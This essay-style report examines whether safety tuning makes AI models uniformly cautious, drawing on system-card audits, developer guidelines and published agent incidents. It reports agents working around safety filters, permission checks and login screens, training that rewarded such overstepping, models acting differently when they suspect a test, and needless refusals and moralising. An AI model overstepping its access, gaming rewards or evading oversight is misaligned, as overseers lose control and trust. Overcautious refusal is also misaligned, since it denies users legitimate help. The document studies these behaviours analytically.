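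Legal but risky choices, such as mountaineering, solo travel or leaving a secure job, raise a further difficulty because a good answer often includes a warning. Suppose a user earns $50,000 in a secure job and could join a new company, with a 30% chance of earning $200,000 and a 70% chance of earning $20,000. The expected income is $74,000, so an adviser who looked only at the average would recommend the move. Under the CRRA formula, applied to income alone, the move is worth about $54,000 to a person with a γ of 0.5, who should take it, and about $40,000 to a person with a γ of 1, who should stay.

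A model that recommended staying would therefore be right for one user and wrong for the other. It would be too cautious only if it gave that advice regardless of what the user had told it about savings, dependants and appetite for risk. A researcher could test this by varying those details and recording separately whether the model declined, warned, asked a question or recommended one option. The researcher would also need to put the same cases to human advisers, who may be cautious too because clients are more likely to blame them for a loss than for a missed opportunity.

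Anthropic's automated audit consists of about 4,100 sessions in which one model plays users and sets up situations for the model under test. Another model scores the behaviour on several dozen scales, including "wet blanket", which covers replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model scored slightly worse on this scale than Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 also scored worse than Mythos 5.

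Anthropic scores support for users' own decisions separately from discouraging tone, and rates Mythos 5.1 above Mythos 5 but below Opus 5 on this scale. Mythos 5.1 therefore apparently moralised more than Mythos 5 while leaving people freer to choose. The scores have two weaknesses as evidence here. The situations are invented and deliberately emphasise edge cases, and the judge was itself a tuned Claude model, whose standard for an excessive warning may share the bias that the scale should detect.

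### What developers ask for in writing

Both Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These show which kinds of caution the companies want.

Anthropic's constitution treats the risks of excessive caution as "just as real" as the risks of harm or dishonesty. Unhelpful answers have downsides too, so the model should not assume that declining is safe. Anthropic also says it may give more specific guidance on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. It acknowledges that the classifiers it uses as filters for Fable 5.1 will block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution".

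OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require "refusal or extra caution". In the October version, OpenAI (2025) changed this to "refusal or safe completion", where a safe completion is an answer that gives as much help as is safe.

Another sentence in the Spec changed in the opposite direction. It lists ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, such as avoiding reasoning errors, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds, and the October version adds controlling side effects. So over the same eight months, OpenAI dropped a call for extra caution from its rule on answering and added a form of restraint that matters mainly when a model acts. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI gives its respect for "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" as a reason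 for having models follow instructions even when some people would disagree with the result.

These documents make it unlikely that either company now wants a timid assistant. Both companies want refusals on a short list of subjects and restraint in agents. Llama's refusal to build a website with debatable content would count as a fault under either document, and Anthropic's "wet blanket" scale measures something the company regards as a fault. But a written aim is weak evidence of what training produces. The people or models that judge answers may reward more caution than the company intended, and the Claude scores suggest that a moralising tone can increase while the company is trying to reduce it.

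### Agents that overstep

An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running programs or using websites. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company classed two of the newest cases as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

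A company's assistants can decline requests every day while its agents act beyond their instructions, probably because the two situations have little in common. An agent that oversteps has usually received a harmless request and met an obstacle while carrying it out, and nothing in the wording of the task resembles the examples it learned to refuse.

Training on tasks can also reward overstepping. Financiarul cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that this happened with OpenAI's agents: when the program that scores a task fails to notice cheating, it gives the reward anyway, and the cheating becomes more likely next time. A little arithmetic shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose finishing the task earns 1, stopping at the obstacle earns 0, and a model that oversteps always finishes the task unless it is caught. If the scorer notices overstepping with probability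 d and deducts c, the average reward for overstepping is

(1 − d) − d × c

Without a deduction (c = 0), overstepping raises the expected score whenever the scorer might miss it. With a deduction of 10, it lowers the expected score once the scorer catches more than one case in 11.

Anthropic found the same kind of incentive in its own training. A small share of the tasks for Mythos 5.1 showed a login screen but gave no password, and the training favoured attempts that got past the screen. The company then checked all its computer-use tasks and found that about half rewarded or allowed such behaviour. It has withdrawn those tasks from future training until it can improve them.

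Anthropic also built a test with login screens in settings that had not had this fault during training. Every Claude model in use tried to guess its way past the screen in every run, so heavy safety tuning did not prevent this behaviour. It is less clear whether the faulty tasks caused it, because the comparison did not include a model that had never trained on them, and a model that had simply learned to complete its tasks might make the same guesses.

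Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The company believes the model did this to complete the user's task, not to pursue an aim of its own. The audit results are consistent with this explanation. Mythos 5.1 bypassed steps that needed human approval slightly more often than Opus 5 did, but it tested the limits of its environment without a reason less often.

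None of this behaviour is thrill seeking, and it may not show a tolerance for risk either, because the agent may have overlooked the possible damage rather than accepted it. Anthropic's audit has a scale for "reckless tool-use", meaning drastic actions that go beyond the request and may be hard to reverse. An agent could do badly on this scale through carelessness alone.

Factual questions give a clearer measure of risk-taking, because answering when unsure is a bet. AA-Omniscience, a test that Anthropic used, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining to answer, so answering raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above one half. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers, while its net score stayed about the same. Its extra answers must therefore have been right roughly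 half the time. A risk-neutral player would be indifferent to such bets and a risk-averse player would decline them, so Mythos 5.1 was more willing to take risks than Mythos 5 on this measure.

### Refusing, advising and acting across three releases

If the same underlying caution governed refusals, advice and actions, all three should shift together when a developer releases a new model. Figures for recent Claude models provide a rough check. Help Net Security reports results from a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox. The last column of the table gives the share of scenarios in which the model used something from outside the sandbox, where that figure exists.

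| | Needless refusals | Discouraging tone | Overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | More, in security-related coding | Slightly more | Less risky behaviour on its own initiative |
| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | From 0.03% to 0% | More | From 39% to 21% |
| Fable and Mythos 5.1 to 5.2 | About 55% fewer filter blocks | – | From 21% to 3.1% |

Sonnet 5 became more cautious in every column, as we would expect if caution were a general trait. The other two releases don't fit that pattern, because Mythos 5.1 overstepped less than its predecessor without refusing more harmless requests, and in the 5.2 models overstepping and blocks both fell sharply. Anthropic can evidently make an agent more restrained without making the product refuse more.

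The comparison is crude because each row mixes different tests, the refusals in the last row come from filters, and the companies change many things between releases. The fall to 3.1% may also overstate the improvement in real use, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Stated suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the output of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in that of any other recent Claude model.

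### The missing control group

The behaviour users see in a deployed model reflects the combined effect of every training stage and the developer's instructions and filters. Public records are also selective. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI cautions that its published incidents do not show how often misalignment occurs. Nineteen cases would be alarming if agents had performed a few thousand tasks, but would suggest very restrained agents if they had performed billions.

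A single documented pattern of overstepping in heavily tuned agents is enough to refute the claim that safety tuning makes models cautious in everything they do. Testing the weaker claim that the same agents would have overstepped even more without the tuning requires running the untuned agents on the same tasks.

Developers may be able to make such a comparison. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the safeguards, and it gives some outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. The company uses them mainly to measure dangerous abilities, such as how much help a model could give with a biological weapon. A version with harmlessness training and one without it could also answer the 5DCR, play the bandit games, advise the user with the secure job and attempt the tasks with the login screen. Since the two would differ mainly in harmlessness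 training, a gap between their results would suggest that safety tuning was the cause.
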